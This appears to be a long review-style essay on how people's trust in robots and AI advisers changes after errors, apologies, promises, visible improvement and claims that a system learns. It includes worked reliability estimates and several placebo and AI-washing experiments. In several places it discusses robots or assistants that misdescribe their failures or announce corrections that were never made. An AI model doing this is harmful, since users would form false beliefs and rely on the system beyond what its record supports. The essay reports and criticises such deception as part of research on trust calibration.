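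Echo ran the same program whether it apologized or denied fault. It had not hit a wrong button, and in round 8 it used a power-up on the asteroids whatever it had said earlier. Its statements gave people no information about how it would play, yet they changed trust by most of a point. Since every participant heard either an apology or a denial, the experiment can't show whether the apology raised trust or the denial lowered it. Sebo and colleagues warn against robots that repair trust by misdescribing their failures, because people may form false beliefs about the robot's abilities and intentions.

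People also distinguish errors from choices when the explanation is straightforward. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a partner led participants into a hazard, then explained either that it had failed to detect the hazard or that it had knowingly taken the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the error repaired every measured aspect of trustworthiness, but explaining the choice repaired only the partner's perceived ability, and participants continued to doubt its goodwill and integrity.

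People in that experiment responded the same way to human and robot partners. This counts against a general rule that people forgive humans and punish machines. Dietvorst and colleagues did find such a difference, but their participants chose between a silent formula and a person. A robot that works alongside someone and explains its actions may receive more of the patience that people show one another.

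Apologies and other verbal repairs work less well when a robot keeps making mistakes. Esterwood and Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made three mistakes and offered an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. The World Economic Forum (2023) reports that none of these fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after the third mistake. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that the common verbal repairs lose their power to restore confidence in a robot's ability and integrity as errors accumulate. It also notes that a denial can be worse than saying nothing.

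The effect of a promise depends especially on whether the robot then improves. Karli and colleagues' cooking robot gained more trust by promising to improve than by only admitting its mistake, but the session ended before anyone could see whether it did. Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, in *Robot Broken Promise?* (2023), tested repeated failures online, using a robot whose words did not match its non-verbal signals and whose apologies sometimes came with a warning or a promise. Tabatabaei and colleagues report that trust fell further when the robot had promised to do better and failed again than when it had not responded to its failure at all. An empty promise can therefore raise trust for a while and then lower it by more than the initial gain, provided that the user notices the next error.

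How well these strategies work also depends on the person. When 400 people checked boxes that a robot picked in a virtual warehouse, apologies and denials worked better on those who had earlier believed the robot could have feelings. For these people, both strategies still worked after the third error. The effect of promises did not depend on this belief in the same way. Whether people thought the robot could plan and act intentionally made no detectable difference to how well any strategy worked.

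This result counts against the view that there is little excess trust to fear. The people on whom repair worked best were responding to the robot's supposed feelings, which have no bearing on whether it will pick the right box. Designers can also encourage the belief that a robot has feelings, for example by giving it a friendly manner. An average over everyone would hide such a susceptible group.

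Participants' attitudes towards robots also mattered in Naderi and colleagues' construction-style tasks. Optimistic participants accepted a single error as normal. The apology made little difference to them, and they didn't ask for new evidence. Pessimistic participants cared most about seeing the robot correct its error. Apologies worked better when the robot was delivering things than when it was providing information. For information tasks, trust recovered more if the robot could show evidence, such as a photograph of the workspace.

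Timing can decide whether the same words have any effect. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a study by Robinette and colleagues (2015) in which a robot that had already made a mistake offered to lead people out of a building in a simulated emergency. More people followed the robot if it tried to repair trust during the emergency than if it had done so earlier, after the mistake. A questionnaire given straight after an error could miss this, because the words mattered most when people had to decide whether to follow the robot, which is also when misplaced trust would be most dangerous.

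*A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly let its human partner down. Compensation raised trust and willingness to work with the robot again more than any other strategy tested, including verbal ones, and it reduced people's discomfort. Moral failures damaged people's moral trust in the robot and their willingness to work with it again more than other failures did.

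Claiming that a repair has already been made can also strongly affect trust. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, the robot's long explanations did the most to rebuild trust after a failure, and its denials did the most to prevent the loss of trust. Participants were also more likely to let the robot work autonomously when their trust was high. One of the long explanations was about a smudged camera, and participants had no way to check whether it was true.

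### Is trust after an error too low?

Researchers often count an attempt to repair trust as unsuccessful if trust doesn't return to its level before the error. That is the wrong standard for a person trying to judge a machine correctly, because an error is evidence about the machine's reliability and some of the lost trust should not return.

A simple calculation shows how much. Suppose a worker in the virtual warehouse starts with no idea how reliable the robot is and treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After watching the robot for a while, the worker's best estimate of its reliability is:

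estimated reliability = (successes + 1) ÷ (successes + failures + 2)

The warehouse robot picked ten boxes and got the third, sixth and ninth wrong, so its actual reliability was 70%. The worker's estimates would have changed as follows.

| Error | Estimate just before | Estimate just after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third box | 75.0% | 60.0% | 15.0 |
| Sixth box | 71.4% | 62.5% | 8.9 |
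| Ninth box | 70.0% | 63.6% | 6.4 |

The worker's trust falls most after the first error, as Nesset and colleagues also found in people. Careful learning from a few observations would produce this sharp fall, though it can look like punishment. The estimate then climbs from 60% back to 71.4% after two correct boxes, without the robot saying anything. An experimenter who asks about trust just after each error therefore measures it at its lowest.

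If an apology raised this worker's expectation from 60% back to 75%, it would count as a complete success by the usual standard, but the worker would then expect more from the robot than its actual 70%. The calculation doesn't show that real participants judge robots as well as this worker does. They may well be harsher, but the lack of full recovery is not evidence that they are.

The meta-analysis has the same problem. A small gain over no repair shows how much words raised trust, but not where trust started or ended up. Even a small gain was excessive if trust without repair was already about right, but a much larger one could have been harmless if trust was far too low.

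Another weakness is that most of the experiments measure trust with ratings, which have no consequences for the people who give them. In the warehouse experiment, participants could say they trusted the robot and still check the serial number on every box against the one on their screen. Ratings can also contradict behaviour. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), people trusted a robot with a modern synthetic voice more during a game, but said in questionnaires that they trusted the default robot voice more. In Sebo and colleagues' game, the group that retaliated most did not report significantly less trust than the others.

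Tabatabaei and colleagues' puzzle experiment suggests that trust depends little on whether a robot identifies and fixes its mistakes. Trust in their robot fell from 6.7 to 5.7 on a seven-point scale after its first failure and then stayed at roughly that level. When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, a vague apology led to much higher trust than saying nothing, even though it admitted only that something might have gone wrong and left the participant to fix it. Naming the fault and fixing it also raised trust, but not significantly more than the vague apology did. With 54 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

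The view also depends on people seeing the errors. In the forecasting experiments, participants learned the true result after every practice forecast. In the robot experiments, the researchers staged errors that were hard to miss, such as a gripper closing on nothing. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use an algorithm when they can't see its errors. Participants in their control group, who had seen no errors, had more confidence in the model than in their own judgement. When a chatbot answers an obscure question wrongly, users usually can't see the error. The users who agreed with Yazan and colleagues' warm chatbot when it was wrong had no reason to punish it, because nothing on the screen showed that it had made a mistake.

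Long-term use may also weaken the punishment. In a study by Alzahrani and colleagues, summarised by Tabatabaei and colleagues, people met a robot over several sessions, and their trust increased even though its error rate stayed the same. The increase appeared both in what they reported and in signs such as smiling. Familiarity can be a good reason for trust if people learn from it when a machine is likely to fail. Kahr and colleagues found something like this among logistics professionals, who came to trust an imperfect planning system as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and adjust them.

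## The view that visible improvement is evidence and deserves trust

A machine that visibly improves gives its users a reason to expect better work from it. Suppose a navigation app sends a driver into heavy traffic three times in its first week and never in its fourth. A driver who still distrusts it because of the first week is ignoring useful information. The driver can judge the improvement from the journeys, without relying on anything the app displays about itself.

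The argument holds only if the improvement is larger than luck would produce and carries over to the next task. Even then, trust has to grow in proportion to the improvement, which is hard to judge from a few results.

Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people abandon algorithms partly because they think humans learn better from mistakes. If so, seeing an algorithm improve should lead some of them to use it again.

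### An adviser that improved over eight rounds

Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, tested this on 452 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants played a call-centre manager and estimated how many calls a new client's hotline would receive on a given day. They knew that an average day brought 5,000 calls, and they saw six facts about each day, such as the weekday and whether the client was running a promotion. They made eight practice estimates and then a ninth, whose accuracy determined their bonus.

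Some participants practised alone. The others saw an adviser's forecast after each practice estimate, and everyone then learned the true number of calls. Berger and colleagues introduced the adviser to some people as an "Industry Expert" and to others as "Prediction Software", but the forecasts were the same.

The two advisers differed in whether they improved. The steady adviser's error moved between 4.5% and 6.3% with no clear trend. The improving adviser's error started at 12.0%, fell to 7.8% in the second round, and then fell more slowly to 4.5% in the eighth. The improving adviser therefore had the higher average error (6.3% against 5.5%), and the two were equally accurate in the last practice round. But the improving adviser had the better recent record, with an average error of 4.8% in rounds five to seven, compared with more than 5% for the steady adviser.

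In the ninth round, participants could revise their estimate after seeing the adviser's forecast. The table gives each group's average weight of advice as a percentage.

| What participants had seen of the adviser | Human expert | Prediction software |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Eight forecasts, no improvement | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| Eight forecasts, steady improvement | 54.9% | 63.6% |

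People who had watched the software err without improving gave it far less weight than people who had never seen its forecasts. Visible improvement closed about two-thirds of that gap, and the difference in weight between the improving and the steady software was statistically significant. Berger and colleagues don't report a test of the remaining gap, between 63.6% for the improving software and 74.6% for the software with no visible record, so it may be due to chance.

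The results for the human expert suggest that people were responding to more than the record. They gave the steady forecasts a weight of 64.2% when these were attributed to the expert and 39.9% when they were attributed to the software, although the forecasts were identical. Improvement did not raise the weight people gave the expert. People may already assume that an expert learns, so the improving expert's large early errors could have mattered more to them than the later progress.

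### How much weight the advice deserved

The table doesn't show whether 63.6% was too much, because Berger and colleagues compared the groups with one another and not with an ideal. *The Belief Update Gate*, a 2026 paper on how people learn to rely on AI, notes that recent reviews have found no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions. But the published error rates allow a rough calculation, though Berger and colleagues did not make it themselves.

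Suppose a participant's final estimate gives a weight of *w* to the advice and 1 − *w* to their own first estimate. Let *u* be the user's typical error and *a* the adviser's. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the expected squared error of the final estimate is:

(1 − w)² × u² + w² × a²

This is smallest when:

w = u² ÷ (u² + a²)

The more accurate estimate should therefore get more weight, but the less accurate one should still get some, because independent errors partly cancel out. Berger and colleagues had given 248 other people a similar task, and their average error was 5.5%. If the adviser's next error is likely to be about 4.5%, the best weight for its estimate is 5.5² ÷ (5.5² + 4.5²), or 0.60. If it is likely to be 5.5%, the user and the adviser are equally accurate, so the best weight is 0.50.

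The improving software's error had levelled off at about 4.5%, which justified a weight of about 60%. It received 63.6%. A participant who ignored the trend and went by its average error of 6.3% would have given it 43%. The steady software's average error justified a weight of about 50%, but it received 39.9%.

The formula can also be run backwards, to find how accurate an adviser would have to be to deserve the weight it got.

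| Prediction software | Weight received | Error that would justify this weight | Error its record suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible record | 74.6% | 3.2% | None available |
| No improvement | 39.9% | 6.8% | 5.5% |
| Steady improvement | 63.6% | 4.2% | About 4.5% |

People treated the steady software as if it typically missed by 6.8%, although it had not missed by more than 6.3% in any practice round. They treated the improving software as slightly more accurate than its latest forecast, which would make sense if they expected a little more progress. On these assumptions, seeing the software improve mostly corrected people's tendency to trust it too little. The group that had never seen the software make a forecast was the most likely to have trusted it too much.

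The result depends on the assumption that the errors are independent. Participants and adviser might go wrong together, for example by underestimating the effect of a promotion. Berger and colleagues set that effect at 20% more calls and did not tell participants its exact size. If the errors have a correlation of *r*, the best weight becomes:

w = (u² − r × u × a) ÷ (u² + a² − 2 × r × u × a)

Shared errors don't cancel, so there is less to gain from mixing in the less accurate estimate. With an adviser error of 4.5%, the best weight on the advice rises from 0.60 to 0.64 at a correlation of 0.3 and to 0.69 at 0.5. It reaches 1 at a correlation of about 0.82, where the user should adopt the advice outright. A correlation of about 0.6 would justify even the 74.6% weight that people gave the software they had never seen. When user and adviser are equally accurate, the best weight stays at 0.50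 for any correlation below 1, so correlated errors do not explain why people gave the steady software so little weight.

Sampling error is a larger problem. The paper's standard errors imply that each group's average weight could be off by roughly 17 percentage points in either direction. So neither 39.9% nor 63.6% differs reliably from the weight the software deserved, although the two differ from each other. Under the formula, the right weight also depended on the participant's own accuracy. Someone who typically missed by 8% should have given the improving software a weight of 76%, and someone who missed by 3.5% should have given it 38%. A sensible average could therefore hide many people who relied on the software too much or too little.

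Getting the weight somewhat wrong adds little error in a task like this. With the steady software, the best mixture of the two estimates has a typical error of 3.89%, and giving the advice a weight of 39.9% raises this only to 3.97%. Misjudging the advice matters more when people must either accept or reject an answer, because they can't combine the two estimates to let the errors cancel out.

### Labels, graphs and corrections

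Participants in the call-centre experiment could see the improvement in the results. Telling users that a system learns is easier than letting them watch it improve, and it also increases trust. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) reports seven preregistered studies in which consumers tended to avoid algorithms' advice because they assumed that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Highlighting an algorithm's ability to learn made people more willing to trust and choose it.

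Reich and colleagues call the assumption "often faulty", but it is correct for a fixed formula. Even when it is true that a system learns, users can't infer from this how good it has become. It can learn quickly and still be worse than the person using it.

The word "learning" may be enough to make people use an algorithm more. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,167 people did financial or healthcare tasks with money at stake. They used algorithms labelled "learning" more than algorithms without the label. If both kinds gave equally accurate advice, the label increased reliance without better advice to justify it, though this could still have helped people who would otherwise have ignored good advice. If the labelled algorithms were more accurate, part of the extra use was a response to better advice.

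The label also seems to have changed how people responded to accuracy. Once the advice became accurate enough, use of the labelled algorithms increased more than use of the unlabelled ones. Perhaps people who expected progress recognised it sooner. This would improve the calibration of their trust when the progress was real, but it could also lead them to mistake a lucky run for learning.

In *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of improvement from that of final performance. In one experiment, 195 people saw graphs of a job candidate's performance and rated how strongly they would recommend the candidate, from 1 to 10. The candidate was either a human or an AI model, and the jobs were in sales, logistics, law and tattoo design. Half the graphs showed constant performance, while the others showed performance that started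 lower and rose to the same final level.

People rated the humans about 0.8 points higher than the AI models when performance was constant, but only about 0.1 points higher when it improved. They also rated an AI model that had improved to a given level nearly a point higher than one that had performed at that level all along. That preference is hard to justify by past performance alone, because the constant model had performed better until the end, when the two were equal. It makes sense only if the improving model is likely to keep improving, which the graphs did not guarantee.

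The preference also depends on how people see the improvement. In an earlier experiment, Milczarski and colleagues showed 208 people photographs of a tattooist's or a machine's early and recent work. Participants preferred constant quality by 1.1 points, perhaps because a bad early tattoo is more vivid than a low point on a graph. A later experiment with 391 people used both photographs and graphs. The humans' lead over the machines shrank from about 1.7 points to 0.6 when performance improved. In all of these experiments, participants rated imaginary candidates and had nothing to lose by choosing poorly.

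People may find a machine's correction more convincing than a person's. For their conference poster *To Err is Human, To Correct is Algorithmic*, Sun and Cryder asked 302 people to choose between an algorithm and a human for a task. When neither had erred, 28% chose the algorithm. When the algorithm had made and corrected an error, 33% chose it, which was not a significant change. But when the human had made and corrected the same error, 56% chose the algorithm.

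The same pattern appeared when accuracy affected people's pay. Sun and Cryder had 476 people predict the incomes of ten US residents and choose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm, which was always more accurate. Seeing the algorithm err put people off, but they returned to it when both they and the algorithm could learn from their errors. Users have good reason to expect software to keep a correction, but only when someone has fixed the cause of the error. A programmer's fix can apply to every later run, while a person may slip back into an old habit.

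### Improvement that people miss

A machine can also improve without earning more trust. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) showed people 300 images of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49. Participants said which colour was more common, saw an automated aid's answer and then gave a final answer. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points for half of the 80 people in the analysis, and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half.

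Participants' trust ratings did not follow the aid's reliability, whether it rose or fell, and their behaviour followed it only weakly. When the aid disagreed with them, people in the improving group became more likely to switch to its answer, by about two percentage points with each step, or ten points over the whole experiment. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but it differed reliably from the trend in the group whose aid got worse. With two possible answers, an aid that is right half the time is no better than guessing, so an ideal user would never have switched to its answers at the start and would always have switched at the end.

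Holland and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, which used similar changes in reliability and found that trust fell in both groups. A researcher at Dalhousie University's Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab describes a study of this kind in which trust kept falling even after the aid had become completely reliable. People may have quickly learned to disregard a poor aid and then stopped checking whether it had improved. They also received no feedback on whether their answers were right, and a nearly even mix of blue and orange squares is hard to check by eye.

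Ground-truth feedback, such as the true number of calls that the call-centre participants saw after every round, helps correct misplaced trust in some settings. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that people who learned the outcome of each prediction tended to give an AI's advice more weight on the next one, although a bad experience lowered that weight. But *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, which gave people immediate feedback on how they performed with an automated aid, found that the aid's initial reliability affected trust but later changes in its reliability did not.

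Part of the explanation may be how easily people could see the improvement. In the call-centre task, they could read the adviser's error from the two numbers and watch it shrink over eight rounds. Feedback on people's own final answers mixes the aid's performance with theirs, and a change from 60% to 70% reliability is hard to notice in a series of right and wrong answers.

Early impressions can last even when people are able to judge the answers. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), 21 of 28 experienced participants who first saw a system at its best said their trust started high and then fell, as its accuracy did. But five participants said their trust fell even as the system became more accurate.

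Improvement is evidence, as this view holds, but people use that evidence unevenly. They gave a smooth, clearly displayed learning curve about as much weight as it deserved, but largely overlooked a larger improvement that was hard to see. Real systems rarely produce smooth curves. Berger and colleagues note that performance can temporarily drop during machine learning, and that they don't know how bad an adviser can be at the start before people give up on it.

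### When a correction wipes out a bad record

Real improvement gives users a reason to discount old errors, but a false report of improvement can lead them to do the same. People revise their beliefs about an automated aid as they see its results. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* describes experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which participants re-estimated an aid's reliability after each of its decisions.

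Suppose a user expects an assistant to be right 70% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if it rested on ten observations, seven right and three wrong. Like the worker in the virtual warehouse, the user adds new results to the old ones, a method that statisticians call a Beta–Bernoulli update:

estimated accuracy = (7 + new right answers) ÷ (10 + all new answers)

If the assistant now gets four answers right and six wrong, the user's estimate falls to 11 ÷ 20, or 55%.

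The assistant then announces that its developers have corrected the problem. A user who believes this completely treats the ten answers as out of date and returns to 70%. If nothing has changed, that estimate is 15 points higher than the evidence supports. The user's mistake was to accept the announcement, not to discard the answers, since old results are a poor guide to a machine that has changed.

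Discarding the record is right if the correction is real. Suppose the assistant gets nine of the next ten answers right. A user who counts every answer equally now estimates its accuracy at 20 ÷ 30, or 67%, while one who dropped the earlier ten estimates it at 16 ÷ 20, or 80%. The second user is probably closer to the truth, because an assistant that was still right only 40% of the time would get nine or more out of ten in about one of every 600 sets of ten. Six out of ten would be much weaker evidence of improvement, because that same assistant would do at least that well about one time in six.

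Before new results arrive, a cautious user can partly trust the announcement. If one in five announcements follows a real correction, the estimate should rise by a fifth of the 15 points, from 55% to 58%. Users of commercial products seldom know that fraction, and developers lower it when they tell users that a system is updating when it isn't.

Repeated announcements do more damage than a single one. Suppose the assistant keeps getting four answers right in every ten and reports a correction after each batch. A user who keeps the whole record estimates its accuracy at 47.5% after three batches, and the estimate moves closer to 40% with each further batch. A user who believes every announcement starts each new batch with an estimate of 70% and ends it at 55%, however long this continues.

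## Does the belief that a machine is learning raise trust when nothing changes?

A false report of improvement can inflate trust only if people believe it and therefore expect more from the machine. Researchers can test this by showing everyone the same outputs and telling only some people that the machine is learning. If those people trust the machine more, the difference must come from what they were told.

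Experiments on apologies and learning curves can't isolate the effect of the claim that a machine is learning. A robot that apologises also admits a mistake and shows good manners, and the improving adviser in the call-centre experiment actually became more accurate.

### Correcting a system that cannot learn

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) expected people to trust a system more if it improved after their feedback, and less if it didn't. Studies of human teams had found that people trusted leaders more when the leaders considered their input and less when they ignored it.

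The study's 153 participants reviewed 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn a box around every face. Everyone marked each result as right or wrong. About half also corrected mistakes by deleting boxes that contained no face and drawing boxes around missed faces. The researchers told only this half that the system would learn from the corrections between rounds.

Every participant saw 18 errors, but at different times. Accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

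People who made corrections thought the system was less accurate than people who made none. They also trusted it less, by a little under half a standard deviation, whether accuracy rose or fell. Participants noticed the real changes, and those who saw accuracy rise rated the change far more favourably than those who saw it stay constant. But they did not trust the system significantly more at the end, even though it had just been right 90% of the time.

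Among people who made corrections, those who saw accuracy rise were also more convinced that the system had used their input correctly than those who saw constant accuracy. The improvement was scripted, so their corrections did not cause it.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the mistakes were easier to remember because fixing them took more effort than approving a correct result. But only the people who made corrections heard that the system was learning, so the experiment couldn't show whether making corrections or hearing that the system was learning had lowered their trust.

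### Separating the claim from the corrections

In the 2026 photograph experiment described earlier, the first of three, Honeycutt and colleagues varied the corrections and the claim separately while keeping accuracy at 80%. They reused two groups from the 2020 study and recruited two new ones, 107 people in total.

| | Told that researchers would receive their answers | Told that the system would update from their answers |
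|---|---|---|
| **Only marked results right or wrong** | 2020 group | New group |
| **Also corrected the boxes** | New group | 2020 group |

Telling people that the system was updating made no detectable difference to how accurate they thought it was (p = 0.68), how much they trusted it or how much improvement they saw in it. Across the groups, people's estimates of its accuracy fell between the first and third rounds, although its actual accuracy never changed.

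Making corrections also had a weaker effect than in 2020. The paper's introduction says that people who made corrections found the system significantly less accurate and trusted it less, but its results don't support this. The difference in estimated accuracy was borderline (p = 0.05, which the paper counts as not significant), and the difference in trust was not significant. The only significant result was that people who made corrections took a more negative view of how the system had changed.

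The claim may have had little effect partly because people believed it only weakly. At the end, those who had heard it rated the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback" 4.7 on average, on a seven-point agreement scale where 4 is neutral. By then they had seen the system make as many mistakes after their feedback as before it, so they may have believed the claim more strongly at the start.

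The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 53 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, but would probably have missed one as small as a fifth of a standard deviation.

Reusing the 2020 data is a limited problem because each column of the table contains one old group and one new one. If people had become warier of AI between the two rounds of recruitment, trust would have fallen about equally in both columns. But the experiment can't show whether the claim has a different effect on people who make corrections than on people who don't, because any such difference would look exactly like a difference between the old participants and the new ones.

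### An improvement that nobody announced

The second experiment replaced the photographs with text. A simple classifier labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that counted most towards each label. Honeycutt and colleagues deliberately gave it flaws, such as treating "hardware" as a sign of history. It labelled 12 of the 15 passages correctly in each of three rounds.

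The 144 participants formed three groups. One group corrected the labels, and another also chose better words to highlight. The researchers told both groups that the system would update from their answers. They told the third group only that human researchers would review its answers later.

All three groups' estimates of the system's accuracy rose significantly from each round to the next, and neither the rise nor their final trust differed detectably between groups. Even the people who heard nothing about updating thought the system was improving, so the claim of learning can't have caused that impression.

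Everyone had read the passages in the same order, so the later passages might have made the system look better. In the third experiment, Honeycutt and colleagues varied the order among 94 computer-science students. Estimated accuracy again rose between the first and third rounds, with or without the claim. But the round explained only about 5% of the variation in estimates, compared with 17% in the second experiment. The fixed order may have caused much of the earlier rise, although the two experiments also had different kinds of participants.

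A system that never changes can also seem to improve because its users are getting to know it. Suppose a sceptical user expects the classifier to be right half the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from ten observations. After one round with 12 right answers out of 15, the user's estimate is (5 + 12) ÷ (10 + 15), or 68%. After two more rounds with the same score, it rises to 72.5% and then 74.5%. A user with an equally firm expectation of 95% accuracy arrives at 86%, 84% and 83% instead. Both users are learning sensibly from the same results, but to the second the system seems to be getting worse.

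Different starting expectations could therefore help explain why estimates rose for text and fell for photographs. The researchers asked for estimates only after each round, so they can't tell what people expected beforehand. The wording of the question may have mattered too. In the photograph experiment, people estimated the system's accuracy in the round they had just finished. In the text experiments, they estimated how likely the system was to label a passage correctly, which invites people to draw on everything they have seen so far.

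### Adjusting the answer instead of teaching the machine

People use an algorithm more when they can change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and they chose between their own predictions and a statistical model's. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. If they chose the model, some had to accept its predictions unchanged, while others could alter them within limits.

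| What people could do with the model's predictions | Chose the model, laboratory experiment | Chose the model, online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Change each by up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |
| Change each by up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| Change each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Change 10 of the 20 predictions freely | 73% | Not tested |

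The laboratory experiment had 288 participants and the online experiment had 816. One group in the laboratory saw the model's predictions and could use them as much or as little as they liked. Letting people change a prediction by up to two percentiles, far less than the model's typical error, worked about as well as letting them change it by up to ten. In the online experiment, people with a ten-percentile limit moved the predictions by only 5 percentiles on average, and those with a two-percentile limit moved them by only 1.3.

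The effect lasted after people had seen how inaccurate the results were. In another experiment, 818 people made ten predictions using an assigned method, learned their average error and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it without any changes, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept its predictions.

People who could adjust the model also had more confidence in it, relative to their confidence in themselves, than people who had to accept its predictions. Some of this difference may have come from what people learned about their own ability. Those who had to accept the model's predictions made none themselves, so they had no errors of their own to learn from.

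The extra use of the model was largely deserved. In the second set of ten, people who relied only on their own judgement were off by 24.5 percentiles on average. Those who used the model's estimates unchanged were off by 18.2, and those who adjusted its estimates by up to ten percentiles were off by 17.9. People chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the model was clearly better than most people's unaided judgement.

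However, being allowed to adjust the model was not evidence that it was accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues used a model that people should have relied on more than they did, and they acknowledge that people might not accept a far less accurate one. If people did accept it, being allowed to adjust it would lead them to rely on it too much.

Participants gained some control over the predictions that determined their pay, but the model didn't learn from their changes, and nobody told them it did. In a further experiment, letting people adjust predictions by up to five percentiles raised their use of a model from 46% to 69%, and their use of another person's predictions from 21% to 41%. The appeal of control therefore doesn't seem to depend on beliefs about machines.

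Later studies mostly support this result. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) retested it with 280 people. Letting them adjust a model reduced their aversion to it, but showing them how it worked had no significant effect. Another paper, *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, compared control over a model's predictions with a say in how the model is built. It only partly confirmed the original finding and raised concerns about reproducibility.

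People may value control because they like having a say, not because they expect better results. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports that, across 17 experiments with 10,825 people, having a choice rarely made participants feel more likely to get the outcome they preferred.

### Obvious mistakes and matters of opinion

Honeycutt and colleagues think the effect of feedback depends on whether it concerns a fact or an opinion. The location of a face in a photograph is a fact, so correcting the box around it feels like fixing a faulty machine's mistake. The best five words for identifying a history passage are partly a matter of opinion, so users who change them may feel they are bringing the system closer to their own way of thinking. Users may also come to accept the system's reasoning as they see more of it, and so judge the system more accurate.

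This last idea fits the text experiments best. People who gave no feedback could not bring the system closer to their own thinking, yet they saw the same improvement as the other groups. They did see the highlighted words and rate their relevance, so they could have grown used to the system's reasoning.

Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments are harder to reconcile with the explanation. Honeycutt and colleagues group them with studies in which users adjust a system to suit their preferences, but Dietvorst's participants were adjusting predictions of students' test results, which are matters of fact. They couldn't see the actual results while making those adjustments.

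The effect on trust may therefore depend on whether users can see that an answer is wrong. Someone who redraws a box around a missed face has just seen the system fail, but a user who moves a prediction from the 60th percentile to the 65th can believe they are improving it. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people's adjustments often made the predictions worse.

Nobody has tested these explanations directly. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity within a single experiment, and that only the text system gave reasons for its answers. The text labels were also as factual as the answers in the face task, because every passage came from either a history or a computer-science textbook. People's estimates of the system's accuracy were about those labels, not the choice of highlighted words.

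### Controls and AI labels with nothing behind them

Other experiments have used placebos, meaning controls or AI features that don't do what people believe they do. *The illusion of control* (2018) tested a slider that supposedly filtered a Twitter feed by popularity. The slider put the posts in random order, but it still raised satisfaction with the feed by about one point on a seven-point scale.

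Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, found a much smaller effect. They had 762 people browse a feed for a minute with a working slider, a placebo slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control at all. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Further experiments with Twitter users, which copied more of the original design, also found little difference.

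The slider in the 2018 study may have been useful after all, because the feed showed only ten posts at a time and moving the slider let people see more of them. Hsu and colleagues removed this advantage by using a feed that loaded more posts as people scrolled.

Only 28% of the people who had the placebo slider used it. Using it raised the estimated chance that someone felt in control from 8% to 12%, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. Neither clicking the swap button nor having a slider without using it did much for satisfaction. Hsu and colleagues conclude that people's expectations of the slider best explain the small effect. Their experiment measured satisfaction, though, and people can enjoy a feed without trusting it.

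False descriptions of AI can also change how people experience a task. Guarino's *Study Finds Gamers Can't Tell 'Adaptive AI' From the Placebo Effect* describes an experiment in which a few dozen people played the survival game *Don't Starve*. They felt more immersed when the researchers told them an AI was adapting the game, although no such AI existed.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), researchers told people that an AI would analyze their webcam image and choose word puzzles of suitable difficulty. The description raised their expectations, and in a second experiment it also raised their ratings of their own performance. It had no significant effect on how many errors they made.

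Believing they have AI support may sometimes improve people's own performance. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people who thought they had AI support responded faster and did better, even when the researchers had told them to expect the AI to perform poorly. Because the improvement came from the people themselves, it was no reason to trust the AI.

A computer mouse gives users much more direct evidence of whether it works. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with the same ordinary mouse, described in three ways. One description was accurate, one said that AI predicted and smoothed the cursor's movements, and one said that AI adjusted the mouse to signals from the user's body.

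Before each task, the students rated how well they expected to do compared with the other versions, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). They gave the ordinary mouse 3.6 on average and each of the two supposed AI versions about 5.6. But a combined measure of speed and accuracy was almost the same for all three (5.54, 5.57 and 5.60 bits per second), and the students' ratings of workload and usability after use showed no reliable difference.

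Even so, most students said in interviews that they had noticed the AI's help, some described the cursor as smoother or faster, and none suspected a deception. A questionnaire may therefore fail to detect a belief that people readily express in conversation. With only 28 students, the experiment could also have failed to detect small differences in performance.

In the mouse experiment, the largest effect appeared before people had used the mouse, but Honeycutt and colleagues asked for no estimates until people had checked 30 photographs. If the claim that the system was updating raised expectations at first, seeing those 30 results could have erased the increase before anyone measured it. Even a temporary increase could matter when someone decides whether to hand over a task just after an assistant has announced that it has learned.

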